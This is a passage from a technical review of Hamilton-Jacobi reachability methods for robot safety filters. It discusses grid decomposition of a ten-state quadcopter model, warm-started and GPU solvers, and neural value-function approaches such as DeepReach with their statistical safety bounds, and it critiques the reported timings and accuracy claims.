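Golpashin and colleagues use a trained network to determine where to add points to a grid. Their problems involve minimizing quantities such as travel time or control effort, with no disturbance or failure set. The points are scattered rather than arranged in rows, and the method interpolates values between them.

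At each step, the algorithm picks a random location. The network receives the local density of points, the distance to the edge of the domain, and the residual, which measures how far the current solution is from satisfying the differential equation there. It then outputs a radius and the percentage of points to add or remove within that radius. The reward increases when the overall residual or the total number of points falls. The network was trained for 200,000 episodes on one two-dimensional problem and then applied to larger problems without retraining.

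| Problem | Points before | Points after | Residual before | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum travel time, 2 states | 1,502 | 666 | 6.82 | 4.87 |
| Stopping a spacecraft's spin, 3 states | 1,502 | 1,170 | 544.6 | 515.2 |
| Spacecraft attitude, 6 states | 5,002 | 1,343 | 10.30 | 10.26 |

In two dimensions, the network added points along creases and removed them from flat regions. When it adjusted the grid while the solver ran, the computation finished 258 s sooner than on the fixed grid, with 487 points and a residual of 4.45. In six dimensions, it removed almost three quarters of the points with hardly any change in the residual. However, 1,343 points in six dimensions is only about three per axis, and a steady residual on such a coarse grid does not show that the solution is accurate.

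The paper bounds the error from using a finite set of points by 1/(λh) times the largest interpolation error, where h is the time step and λ is the discount rate. For h = 0.01 and λ = 2, an interpolation error of 1 mm could become 5 cm. Using the bound requires knowing the interpolation error of a solution that is itself unknown. The proof also requires λ to exceed the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, but neither spacecraft problem has a discount.

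This error control does not guarantee safety. The network is meant to reduce a root-mean-square residual over sampled points, which can stay small while the solution is badly wrong in a small region. The error can also be large everywhere despite a low residual. Without discounting, the equation contains only the slopes of V, so adding the same constant to every value leaves the residual unchanged. In a reachability problem, adding half a metre to V would move the boundary of the safe set. Golpashin and colleagues call the residual an "empirical indicator" and leave for future work estimates that connect it to the true error.

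## The combined method on the ten-dimensional quadcopter

In 2021, Herbert and colleagues applied all three techniques to the ten-dimensional quadcopter. They split the model into its three subsystems, started each update from the previous solution, and ran each computation on a coarse grid before a fine one. Updating the safe set took about two minutes on a laptop, compared with three hours for decomposition alone. The result covers all ten states, but it assumes an empty rectangular room and wind that is limited separately along each axis.

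### Computing times

The room is 5 m square, and the drone must stay between heights of 0.35 and 2.8 m. Speeds above 3.5 m/s along any axis and tilts above 22.5 degrees also count as failures. The drone can command up to 14 degrees of pitch and roll, and its thrust ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 times its weight. The model is the near-hover one described earlier, except that wind now acts on the drone's acceleration instead of its velocity.

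The first safe set was computed for wind of up to 0.3 m/s² along each axis, which is three standard deviations. For the update, Herbert and colleagues replaced this bound with one estimated from simulated flight in wind using Gaussian-process regression. They ran the computations on a 2015 MacBook Pro.

| Computation | Decomposition only | With warm start | With warm start and coarse grid |
|---|---|---|---|
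| First solution, x (4 states) | 5,797 s | No earlier solution | 143.6 s |
| First solution, y (4 states) | 5,645 s | No earlier solution | 145.6 s |
| First solution, z (2 states) | 1.7 s | No earlier solution | 1.4 s |
| **First solution, total** | **11,444 s** | | **290.6 s** |
| Update, x | 5,752 s | 659.4 s | 42.3 s |
| Update, y | 5,535 s | 667.3 s | 80.3 s |
| Update, z | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
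| **Update, total** | **11,288 s** | **1,327 s** | **123 s** |

The paper gives a total time of 9,656 s (2.7 hours) for the first solution with decomposition only, but the three parts of that total add up to about 11,444 s (3.2 hours), the figure in the table above. With the corrected total, the coarse grid made the first solution 39 times faster, compared with 33 times using the printed total. For the update, warm-starting cut the time by a factor of 8.5 and the coarse grid cut it by a further factor of 10.8, a combined speedup of 92.

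These factors make warm-starting look more valuable than it was in the combined method. The coarse-to-fine computation took 290.6 s without an earlier solution and 123 s with one, so warm-starting made it only about 2.4 times faster. The two runs used different wind bounds, but the two problems took almost the same time to solve with decomposition alone.

Before the update, the x and y subsystems had the same equations, limits and wind bound, so one solution could serve for both. That would halve the time for the first safe set to about 145 s. After the update, the y subsystem took almost twice as long to solve as x, presumably because the learned wind bounds differed. Solving the three subsystems in parallel would reduce the update time to 80.3 s, the time for y.

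Each four-dimensional grid had 5.76 million points, and a solution from scratch took almost exactly 1 ms per point. This matches the rate used for the earlier estimate of 3 million years for a full ten-dimensional grid. The two-dimensional grid had 10,000 points and took only 0.1 to 0.2 ms per point. Since the time per point rises with the dimension, 3 million years is probably too low.

It is less clear how much accuracy the faster method loses. Herbert and colleagues plot its safe set for the x subsystem over the one computed from scratch, but they do not report the distance between the boundaries, the difference in volume, the size of the coarse grid or the stopping tolerance. As in the braking car example, a solver that starts from a coarse answer can stop while most of the coarse grid's error remains, so some of the 39-fold speedup may come from stopping at a less accurate answer.

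### The simulated flight

Herbert and colleagues then flew the ten-state quadcopter in the Crazyflie simulator, again assuming exact position measurements. A linear-quadratic regulator steered the drone along a three-dimensional figure-eight path, so the flight did not test the filter on a learned controller. The system learned only to estimate the wind. The filter's guarantee does not depend on the controller, but a network that is still exploring would probably reach the boundary of the safe set more often.

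The flight began in still air, then wind started in one corner of the room. Its average strength reached 3.9 m/s² at the room's edge, 13 times the initial bound. The drone retreated to a smaller level set of the old value function while the computer calculated a new one, then followed the figure-eight again as closely as the new safe set allowed. Updates took 206.6 s on average, 1.7 times as long as in the timing study, probably because the computer was also running the simulator and the controller.

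A drone flying at 1 m/s covers 207 m in that time, about 40 times the width of the room, so its safety during an update depends on the retreat. The paper does not discuss a possible limit on the size of the retreat. The failure function is the distance to the nearest limit in position, speed or tilt. The tilt limit is 0.39 radians, so V* cannot exceed 0.39 unless the function rescales the units. Without rescaling, even a small level set would include hovering about half a metre from a wall. If the wind reaches farther into the room than that, no level set is sure to keep the drone out of the wind.

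The paper shows a single flight and gives no collision rate or comparison run. Herbert and colleagues left hardware tests for future work. An earlier experiment, reported in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested the retreat on a real quadrotor using a simple point-mass model. The drone learned to follow a vertical path near the ground and never crashed. When the experimenters switched on a fan, the drone moved away from the disturbed air but did not compute a new safe set for the fan.

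### Thrust, tilt and heading

Herbert and colleagues conclude that systems with more than three dimensions can now update their safety guarantees during operation. This is correct for the equations as written. The three subsystems share no controls, and leaving the room in any direction is a failure, so the smallest of the three subsystem values is the exact V*, apart from numerical error. The filter can override one axis and leave the other two to the regulator. On a real drone, the guarantee depends first on how accurate the near-hover model is.

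The model ignores the effect of thrust on sideways motion. At a tilt of 14 degrees, it predicts a sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s² whatever the thrust. The real value ranges from 1.4 m/s² at minimum thrust to 3.3 m/s² at maximum thrust, so the error can reach 1.0 m/s², more than three times the initial wind bound.

Because the wind in this version acts on acceleration, a wider wind bound can cover the error. The horizontal subsystems then assume that thrust always takes its worst value, which reduces guaranteed braking from 2.1 to 1.1 m/s² with wind of 0.3 m/s². Even if the drone could tilt instantly, its stopping distance from 2 m/s would increase from 0.9 m to 1.8 m, in a room where no point is more than 2.5 m from a wall. The learned wind bound may capture part of the error from flight data, but it depends only on the state, while the error also depends on the thrust.

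Tilting also reduces lift. With pitch and roll both at 14 degrees, the upward part of the thrust falls by about 6 per cent. At hover thrust, this reduces the drone's upward acceleration by nearly 0.6 m/s², almost twice the initial bound on vertical wind.

The model also leaves out yaw, the drone's rotation about its vertical axis. Herbert and colleagues justify this by keeping pitch and roll small, but small tilts do not keep the heading fixed, so a separate controller must. If the heading drifts by 7 degrees, a full pitch command also accelerates the drone sideways at 0.3 m/s², which uses up the entire initial wind bound.

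### Obstacles in the room

An empty rectangular room suits the decomposition because each wall limits only one coordinate. A round pillar in the middle of the room constrains p_x and p_y together, so representing it exactly would require the x and y subsystems to share an eight-dimensional grid. With 50 points per dimension, that grid would have 3.9 × 10¹³ points and take up 156 TB.

The simplest safe alternative is to assume the worst about the missing coordinate. For a pillar with a radius of 0.5 m, the x subsystem would have to treat every position within 0.5 m of the pillar's centre in x as a collision, whatever p_y is. This would turn the pillar into a wall-to-wall barrier 1 m thick, covering 20 per cent of the floor instead of 3 per cent. The barrier would cut the room in two, so the drone could no longer fly a figure-eight through the middle.

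Enclosing an obstacle in a box wastes less space, although a cube around a spherical obstacle, such as a hanging lamp, has 91 per cent more volume than the obstacle. The value function for the box also has to be combined with the one for the walls, and taking the smaller of the two can misclassify unsafe states as safe.

For example, suppose a tall cabinet stands against a wall and sticks out 1 m into the room. The drone is flying along the wall toward the cabinet at 3 m/s, 0.1 m from the wall and 1 m from the cabinet. Assume for simplicity that it can accelerate at 2 m/s² along either axis without delay and that there is no wind. It needs 2.25 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time. With full braking it reaches the cabinet after 0.38 s, and in that time it can move 0.15 m sideways.

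The exact value function for the cabinet alone is positive, because the drone could move 0.1 m sideways and pass behind the cabinet, where the wall is. The value function for the walls is also positive, because the drone is flying parallel to the wall and could continue that way if the cabinet were not there. The smaller of two positive values is positive, so the drone appears safe even though a crash is certain. An engineer has to notice this leaking corner, like the earlier ones, and can then prevent it here by extending the cabinet through the wall in the model or by intersecting the cabinet's subsystem tubes, which is more conservative.

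A different choice of four states can represent round obstacles. Tonkens and colleagues' hardware tests used a quadcopter model with two position coordinates and two velocities. All four were on one grid, so a circular obstacle needed no enclosing box. The drawback is that the model treats tilt as a command that takes effect immediately. The pitch response in the ten-state model has a time constant of 0.65 s, during which a drone at 2 m/s travels 1.3 m.

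### Wind in one corner

Wind in one corner of a room causes the same difficulty as a pillar, because its strength depends on both horizontal coordinates. The x subsystem contains only p_x, v_x, θ_x and ω_x, so its wind bound can vary with p_x but not with p_y. A valid bound at each p_x must therefore cover the strongest wind across all values of p_y. Herbert and colleagues do not explain how they converted the corner wind into separate bounds for the three axes.

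Separate bounds can exclude much more of the floor than is dangerous. Suppose that, in a corner 1 m square, the wind pushes the drone toward both walls harder than the drone can resist. This is plausible at the wind strength used in the simulation, because at 14 degrees of tilt the drone can accelerate sideways at only 2.4 m/s², less than the wind's average of 3.9 m/s² at the room's edge. The dangerous corner is 4 per cent of the floor, but separate bounds exclude a strip 1 m wide along the whole of one wall in the x subsystem and another along the other wall in the y subsystem, which together cover 36 per cent. Using the average wind along each wall would avoid this loss, but the bound would then be too small in the corner, so the guarantee would not hold there.

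Separate bounds also allow the strongest wind on all three axes at once. If the total wind never exceeds 3.9 m/s² but can blow in any direction, each axis needs a limit of 3.9, so the computation covers combined winds of up to 6.8 m/s². The three-sigma rule also becomes slightly weaker, because if the errors on the axes are independent, the chance that all three wind components stay within their bounds at a given state is 99.1 per cent instead of 99.7.

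### Grid spacing

The paper gives the total number of points in each four-dimensional grid but not the number along each axis. A total of 5.76 million could mean 49 points per axis or, for example, 60 along two axes and 40 along the other two. With about 50 points per axis, the speeds on the grid are 0.14 m/s apart. At 3 m/s, an error of one grid step in speed changes the stopping distance by about 0.2 m, or 8 per cent of the distance from the centre of the room to a wall.

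The plotted comparison between the fast and slow methods cannot reveal this kind of error if both use the same fine grid. A comparison of different programs is more informative. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) compares its solver with Mitchell's MATLAB toolbox on a four-dimensional problem with 60 points per axis. With a first-order formula for the slopes, the two programs' values differed by at most 0.000007. With a second-order formula, which should be more accurate, the largest difference was 0.25. The paper does not explain this larger difference or say where on the grid it occurs. If it is near the boundary of the safe set and the values are in metres, it would be large enough to matter in a 5 m room.

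### Changes during an update

An update that takes 206.6 s is useful only if the wind it models has not changed by the time it finishes. The safe-learning framework on which Herbert and colleagues build treats the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state. This roughly describes the wind from a stationary fan, but not gusts moving through a room. The exact result for fully separate subsystems in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* also concerns systems whose equations do not change over time.

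Even a steady wind can exceed the bound as the drone moves through it. *A General Safety Framework* includes a formula for how long the bound is certain to remain valid along any path:

Δt = m / ((L_d + L_D) · C)

Here m is how far the current disturbance lies inside the bound, L_d and L_D limit how quickly the disturbance and the bound change from one state to the next, and C is the maximum speed at which the state can change. Suppose the current wind is 0.1 m/s² inside the bound, and both the wind and the bound change by at most 1 m/s² per metre. For a drone flying at 3.5 m/s, counting only its change of position, the formula guarantees that the bound will hold for 0.014 s. The bound will usually hold for much longer, but this is not guaranteed for an entire update, so the drone has to keep measuring the wind and be ready to retreat again.

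### Faster grid solvers

Grid solvers have become much faster since 2021. In 2026, Weekly and Bayen used a workstation graphics card to solve their four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 ms with 31 points per dimension and in 0.22 s with 51. Stanford's established library took 0.15 s and 3.9 s on the same card. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) describes another package that runs on graphics processors.

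An earlier design used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. In *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2020) used it to solve a four-state car model in 0.176 s. They also drove a small robot car among traffic cones, using value functions computed in advance. They waited 0.2 s before switching to each new one, to imitate an onboard FPGA, and enlarged the radius of each cone from 0.08 to 0.75 m to allow for errors in the car model.

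| Solver | Problem | Grid points | Horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 2021 | Quadcopter x subsystem, from scratch | 5.76 million | Until convergence | 5,752 s |
| FPGA, 2020 | Car | 2.59 million | 0.5 s | 0.176 s |
| OptimizedDP on a desktop processor | Same car | 2.59 million | 0.5 s | 3.0 to 3.4 s |
| OptimizedDP on a desktop processor | Another four-state system | 13 million | Not given | 19 to 23 s |
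| Graphics card, 2026 | Pursuit | 0.92 million | Not given | 0.016 s |
| Graphics card, 2026 | Pursuit | 6.77 million | Not given | 0.22 s |

The times of 5,752 s and 0.22 s are for grids of similar size, but their ratio of about 26,000 is not a reliable measure of speedup. The hardware differed, and Herbert and colleagues ran their solver until the values converged, while Weekly and Bayen used a fixed horizon and do not give its length for the four-dimensional problem. Weekly and Bayen's times are for single precision. Double precision is 21 to 33 times slower on their card and takes about 0.54 s for the smaller grid. In four dimensions, the choice of precision changes the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of the cells in the tube. These cells lie along the boundary, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating that band as uncertain.

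The equations of motion also determine the size of the time step. In the quadcopter model, pitch can change at 3.1 radians per second as it returns from its limit. With 50 grid points across the permitted range, pitch crosses a cell in 5 ms at that rate, whereas position takes 29 ms at top speed. The stability limit that Weekly and Bayen use would then require at least 260 steps for each second of backward time. A problem without such fast states could need far fewer.

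The OptimizedDP tests show that grid size alone can be a misleading guide to computation time. A five-dimensional problem with 102 million points took 7 s, while a six-dimensional one with 244 million took 24 hours. That is about 12,000 times as long for 2.4 times as many points. The two tests used different systems, and the paper does not give their horizons. A second table in the same paper lists 0.72 s for a five-dimensional grid with 102 million points.

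The FPGA used by Bui, Lu and colleagues took 67 steps on 2.59 million grid points in 0.176 s, or about a billion point updates per second. At that rate, the quadcopter's x subsystem would take about 1.5 s to compute each second of backward time. Braking from top speed takes about 2 s, including the time to tilt, so the solution might converge after about 3 s of backward time, which would take about 5 s to compute. This rough estimate extrapolates from a car model and a simple slope formula, but it suggests that modern hardware could solve each subsystem from scratch faster than the combined method updated it in 2021.

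None of these solvers makes a full ten-dimensional grid feasible. Weekly and Bayen still recommend decomposition or learned approximations above four dimensions, and OptimizedDP handles at most six. Bui, Lu and colleagues present their chip as a complement to decomposition, since some systems cannot be split into parts with fewer than four dimensions.

### What a warm start is still worth

Faster solvers reduce the time that a warm start can save. If solving a subsystem from scratch takes 5 s, the factor of 2.4 from the 2021 timings saves about 3 s, compared with almost three minutes on the laptop. On the smaller pursuit grid, it would save about 10 ms. Starting from l also avoids the unnecessary caution that can remain when the solver starts from an old solution after conditions improve.

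Weekly and Bayen's timings show that small four-dimensional grids can be solved again whenever obstacles change, at least on a workstation. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for robots, their smaller pursuit problem took 54 ms, which still allows about 19 updates per second. For grids of this size, the timings contradict the view in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) that solving the problem again is impractical for a deployed robot.

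A warm start is more useful on a finer grid. Going from 51 to 101 points per dimension multiplies the computation by about 30, so the 0.22 s pursuit problem would take nearly 7 s. At that resolution, a robot might get its new safe set in time only if the update needs just a few steps. In six dimensions, where OptimizedDP took a day, a 2.4-fold speedup would save 14 hours.

A warm start can also be combined with a fast solver. Weekly and Bayen's solver would first need to limit V by l instead of by its previous value, as described earlier, so that the safe set can grow again after the wind weakens.

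A faster solver also does not shorten the other parts of an update. In the two-dimensional drone test, collecting wind data and fitting the Gaussian process took longer than computing the safe set, and the same could happen in ten dimensions once each subsystem takes only seconds. Weekly and Bayen have not tested their solver as a safety filter on a robot. They propose a trial in which the disturbance changes during a mission and the robot uses a recomputed safe set, a precomputed one or a neural approximation. Adding a warm-started solver to that trial would show how much starting from the earlier solution still helps.

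## Reachability above four dimensions without a full grid

The near-hover quadcopter splits into small subsystems because its model leaves out most of the links between thrust, tilt and heading. A fuller model with 13 states restores them. It describes the drone's orientation with a quaternion (four numbers that encode a rotation), and the direction of thrust depends on that orientation. A self-contained group that includes p_x must also include v_x, all four quaternion components and all three rotation rates. With these nine states, a grid with 50 points per dimension would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ points even after decomposition.

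For systems like this, researchers usually replace the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a horizon and returns an estimate of V. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has roughly half a million weights, and that number barely changes with the state dimension. But the estimate has no error bound, so a separate step has to verify which of the states classified as safe are actually safe.

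### Training a network on the equation

Most of these methods descend from DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021. DeepReach needs no examples of correct values, because the variational inequality itself supplies the training signal. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, describe a common form. If s is the length of the horizon in seconds (s = −t) and O is the network's output, the estimate is

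V_θ(x, s) = l(x) + s · O_θ(x, s)

where θ stands for the weights. At s = 0 the estimate equals l whatever the weights are, so the starting condition always holds. Training draws random states and horizons and computes the residual at each one:

min { ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ), l(x) − V_θ }

The residual is zero for the true value function, so training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the residual's average size. Differentiating the network gives the slopes without using neighbouring grid points. Training starts with short horizons and lengthens them gradually, since the value at a long horizon depends on the values at shorter ones.

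A small average residual does not make the answer right. Suppose a parachutist descends at 1 m/s over flat ground, can steer sideways at up to 1 m/s, and fails on touching the ground. The failure function is the height y, and the true value is y − s. But the function

W = y − min(s, |x|)

also has a residual of zero everywhere except along a few creases. It marks a parachutist directly above x = 0 as safe forever at any height. A smooth network would have to round off the crease at x = 0, where the residual is then about −1, but a narrow strip contributes little to an average over random states.

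Jang and Xiao prove that, when there is no disturbance, any function with bounded slopes that starts from l and has zero residual almost everywhere lies at or above the true value, so any such error is on the unsafe side. Real networks never reach exactly zero residual, and in practice DeepReach errs in both directions.

### Labels from simulated control

Feng and colleagues give the network approximate answers as well as the equation. They obtain these from model predictive control (MPC), which searches for good controls by simulating their consequences:

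1. Pick a random state and horizon.
2. Simulate 100 random variations of a control sequence and score each by the lowest l along its trajectory.
3. Keep the best sequence and vary it again, for ten rounds in total.
4. Use the best score as the label for the starting state. States along the best trajectory provide further labels at no extra cost.

No single control sequence can do better than the optimal one, so each label is at or below the true value, apart from time-step error. The network trains first on the labels, then on the labels and residual together. As the horizon lengthens, new simulations use the network's values at their endpoints, which keeps the search short. A final stage multiplies the penalty by 100 for states that the network classifies as safe but the label classifies as unsafe.

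The tests covered four systems. The recovered volume is the share of the state space still marked safe after a statistical correction (described below) that allows at most 0.1 per cent of those states to be unsafe. The last system has a goal to reach, so its figures are shares of the true reachable set.

| System | Dimensions | Reference answer | DeepReach | With MPC labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
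| Drone between floor and ceiling | 3 | Grid: 26.22% is safe | 0% | 24.62% |
| Racing car on a track | 7 | None | 0% | 76.08% |
| Quadrotor avoiding a cylinder | 13 | None | 71.26% | 93.69% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | Decomposition | 38.21% | 97.14% |

The drone moves only vertically, and its third dimension is a constant that sets the strength of its motor. Even on this small problem, DeepReach alone classified far too many states as safe. A network trained only on about 10 million labels recovered nothing, whereas 300 starting states were enough when combined with the equation. The amount of data needed depended more on the difficulty of the problem than on its dimension. The car needed 300,000 starting states, and training with 150,000 recovered nothing, while the 13-state quadrotor needed only 30,000.

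Feng and colleagues also used the car's value function as a safety filter for a controller trained by imitation. Without the filter, the car left the track in all 30 drives, after 36 m on average. With it, the car completed every 25-second drive and covered 187 m on average. The method does not handle disturbances, which they name as a limitation. When disturbances can act adversarially, one good simulation is no longer enough to establish that a state is safe.

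### Training without slopes

DeepReach depends on accurate slopes, which are hard to learn where V has creases. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, avoid them by working in discrete time, with the Bellman-Isaacs recursion

V(x, k) = min { l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }

where k counts time steps. The method assumes that controls and disturbances enter the motion linearly, so in continuous time the best choice is full effort one way or the other. To find the direction, the algorithm simulates one step with a control at its upper limit and one at its lower limit, then compares the network's values at the two resulting states. Four controls take eight evaluations. A second network learns to imitate these choices, and the value network learns from the simulated results. Training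 divides the horizon into windows and works backward, freezing each finished window before starting the one before it.

In discrete time, the best control may lie between the limits. Considering only the limits is conservative when there is no adversary, and the loss disappears as the time step shrinks.

In one test, two cars with ten states between them had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle, with a horizon of 8 s. From ordinary starting positions, the learned policy succeeded in 99.7 per cent of 100,000 runs, compared with 2.5 per cent for DeepReach with MPC labels. With a single network instead of windows, the success rate fell to 9.3 per cent. In another test, a 13-state quadrotor flew through a gate 1 m square. After the statistical correction, which here allowed 1 per cent of the states to be unsafe, 3.65 per cent of the state space was still marked as safe, compared with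 none for either of the two earlier methods. The learned policy succeeded from 4.8 per cent of random starts. The certified set therefore contains roughly three quarters of the volume that the policy could handle, but it is unknown how much more an optimal policy could handle.

The 80-dimensional result is a smaller advance than its dimension suggests. On an 80-state publisher–subscriber system with no disturbance, the new method and DeepReach with MPC labels both had a false positive rate of 2.1 per cent of all classifications, and their mean squared errors were 0.023 and 0.026. The method's ability to handle an adversary matters more in a four-state game where one vehicle tries to hit another. In 20,000 simulated games, 206 states that the network had marked as safe ended in a collision, compared with 1,569 for a grid solution from OptimizedDP, which had visible numerical artefacts. Each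 value function was tested with its own policies, so the comparison measures how consistent the values are with the policies, not how close they are to the true answer.

### A contraction without a discount

Training can also fail because of a poorly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, address this by changing how they approximate the equation. They replace the time derivative with a difference over a step Δt, and the Hamiltonian with a difference over a short move of duration Δs:

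[V(x, t + Δt) − V(x, t)]/Δt + [max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) − V(x, t)]/Δs = 0

Solving for V(x, t) and adding the limit l gives

V(x, t) = min { l(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) }

with β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). Since training works backward, V at t + Δt is already known. Like the discounted update of Akametalu and colleagues, this one is a contraction, with β in the role of γ, but it leaves the original problem unchanged. With steps of 0.02 s and 0.005 s, β is 0.8, so the difference between any two candidates for V at time t halves about every three updates.

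Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this scheme converges to the true value function as both steps shrink to zero. The theorem does not cover the networks, one per time step, that approximate this solution. The method also assumes no disturbance. In the larger problems, training uses the lower of two estimates, one from the update above and one from simulating the current policy, to push the remaining errors toward the safe side.

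They tested the method on the vertical drone, the 13-state quadrotor and a 40-state publisher–subscriber system. The main score is the intersection over union of the states the network marks as safe and the states its own controller keeps safe in simulation. At each method's best learning rate, Contract2Reach scored 0.996, 0.993 and 0.963, while DeepReach with MPC labels scored 0.974, 0.998 and 0.983. A perfect score would not prove the safe set correct, because a network scores 1 if it predicts exactly which states a bad controller fails to keep safe, even if a better controller could have saved many of them.

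### The 40-dimensional benchmark

The publisher–subscriber system has a structure that makes its true answer cheap to compute. In Lee and colleagues' version, one publisher state x₀ influences 39 subscriber states, each with its own control:

ẋ₀ = −0.5 x₀

ẋᵢ = −x₀ − 0.5 xᵢ + 0.4 uᵢ − 20 x₀² xᵢ

Nothing influences the publisher, so its state x₀ decays exactly as e^(−0.5s). Given this path, each subscriber follows its own linear equation. Its control can move it anywhere within an interval around the point it would reach without control. The goal is to bring the states close to zero, so the best control moves each subscriber to the point of its interval nearest zero. This leaves a one-dimensional search over the arrival time.

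The 40-dimensional system consists of 39 two-state subsystems that share one uncontrolled state. Going from 40 to 80 dimensions adds 40 more of these subsystems. The networks are given no information about this structure, so the benchmark tests whether training works with many inputs. However, it provides little evidence about a machine with 40 states that all affect one another.

Lee and colleagues used the low-compute answer to check the networks closely and found errors that overall scores don't show. They compared the predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices. DeepReach with MPC labels, which had the best overlap score, produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices and no boundary on 9. Contract2Reach produced the wrong number on 27 and always produced a boundary. On its ten worst slices, though, the boundary was off by 0.35 on average (using the 95th percentile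 of the distances on each slice), in a space where each state ranges from −1 to 1.

Random sampling misses these errors because random states in 40 dimensions are very similar. The average of the 39 squared subscriber values is almost always close to 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the goal requires an average below 0.0625, so even a million random states leave most of the boundary unexamined.

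### A ten-dimensional quadrotor among spheres

In November 2026, Jang and Xiao tested a network on a problem that is harder to decompose. Their quadrotor has the same ten states as the near-hover model, but it flies among spheres, which couple its three position coordinates. A 10-degree limit on the total tilt command also couples the x and y controls. Solving the problem on a full grid is infeasible, so there is no ground truth for comparison.

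One network works for every arrangement of spheres, whereas DeepReach needs new training for each. This is possible because the method caps the failure function at a small positive constant, which leaves the safe set unchanged. With a horizon of 1 s, no sphere more than 2.5 m away can then affect the value, so the network takes only the nearby ones as input. It accepts up to six, and if more are nearby, the program merges pairs into larger spheres that cover both, which is conservative.

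The training also favours conservative estimates of safety. The network can only subtract from a slightly smoothed version of the failure function. Training pushes V as high as it can while penalising any state where V would fall even under the best control, rather than pushing the residual to zero. If V met this condition everywhere and never exceeded l, it would be at or below the true value wherever it marked a state as safe. Training also searches for the worst violations and revisits them, but Jang and Xiao do not claim that the finished network satisfies the condition everywhere.

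The table gives the results for scenes on which they also trained DeepReach separately. The sparse and dense scenes are rooms 8 m square, with up to 6 spheres in the sparse scenes and 10 to 14 in the dense ones. The large room is 24 m square and has 41 to 59 spheres. PCR+ExactBC is an earlier type of network that takes the obstacles' positions and sizes as inputs.

| Method | Sparse: recovered | Sparse: collisions | Dense: recovered | Dense: collisions | Large: recovered | Large: collisions |
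|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR+ExactBC | 0.998 | 0.05% | 0.990 | 0.60% | 0.978 | 0.18% |
| DeepReach, trained per scene | 1.000 | 0.10% | 0.997 | 0.29% | 0.998 | 13.2% |
| Jang and Xiao | 0.995 | 0.004% | 0.793 | 0.16% | 0.964 | 0.025% |

Their network had the fewest collisions in every setting, but in the dense scenes it missed about a fifth of the reference safe set. Merging spheres probably caused this loss, since 59 per cent of the dense views contained merged spheres larger than any in the training data. Over all 16 dense scenes, the network recovered 0.858 of that set.

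The reference safe set contains the states from which at least one of 1,027 fixed control sequences avoids every sphere for one second. It lies inside the true safe set and probably misses states that need a precise manoeuvre. The share of the true safe set that the network recovers could therefore be lower than the figure in the table.

### What simulated flights can prove

Because this test has no wind, a flight in which the network's policy avoids every sphere shows that a safe control exists for that starting state and that second, apart from errors in the simulation. With wind, the same flight would show only that the drone avoided the spheres under one particular gust.

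A collision is harder to interpret, because either the value or the policy may be wrong. In the large room, 99.3 per cent of the states that DeepReach marked as safe were in the reference safe set, yet its policy crashed from 13 per cent of the marked states. Most of these crashes therefore started from safe states, and happened because the controller derived from the network's gradients failed to avoid a collision.

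The lowest collision rate, 0.004 per cent, is based on very few collisions. Jang and Xiao simulated 2,000 flights in each of four sparse scenes. If that rate pools their three training runs, it represents one collision in 24,000 flights. The flights also started from states spread across the whole safe set. The rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent for flights that started within half a metre of a sphere, where a safety filter has to act.

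At a tilt of 10 degrees, this drone can brake at about 1.7 m/s², so stopping from 2 m/s takes at least 1.2 s, which is longer than the one-second horizon. A state can therefore pass the test even though a crash just after the first second is already unavoidable.

Jang and Xiao could check their network more strictly on a three-state Dubins car, because a grid could supply the true answer. In nine settings with at most six obstacles in view, the network marked no unsafe state as safe beyond the grid's tolerance, and its policy never collided. All its failures came in crowded scenes with merged obstacles. The policy derived from the grid solution collided in 0.09 per cent of runs, so a small collision rate alone does not distinguish a network from a grid.

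### A statistical bound

Simulations can also support a formal statement about probability. Feng and colleagues and Jang and Xiao both use methods that Lin and Bansal developed. The engineer draws random states that the network marks as safe, simulates the network's policy from each, and raises the threshold for safety from 0 to some δ until the failures no longer count as safe. The result has the form

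probability that V(x) ≤ 0, for a random state x with V_θ(x) > δ, is at most ε

and it holds with confidence 1 − β. The reasoning resembles quality control. If a fraction ε of the certified states were unsafe, the chance of drawing N of them without finding one would be (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, that chance falls to 10⁻¹⁶ after about 37,000 draws. Jang and Xiao use a more cautious formula, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which gives 75,683 simulations for the same values.

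The number of simulations does not depend on the state dimension, which is a major advantage of this method. A bad network results in a smaller safe set. After the correction in the large room, the safe set still covered 78 per cent of the state space with Jang and Xiao's network and 69 per cent with PCR+ExactBC, but only 4 per cent with the separately trained DeepReach.

But the bound applies to states drawn at random, and a robot does not visit states at random. Suppose all the unsafe states lie in a thin layer along the boundary, and this layer makes up 1 per cent of the certified set. An unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent over the whole set then allows 10 per cent of the layer to be unsafe. A learned controller that the filter often has to override will keep the robot in that layer much of the time. If there is a disturbance, the simulations would also have to include the worst case. A learned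 adversary may produce a weaker disturbance than that, and the bound would then hold only against that adversary.

### Proving the network correct

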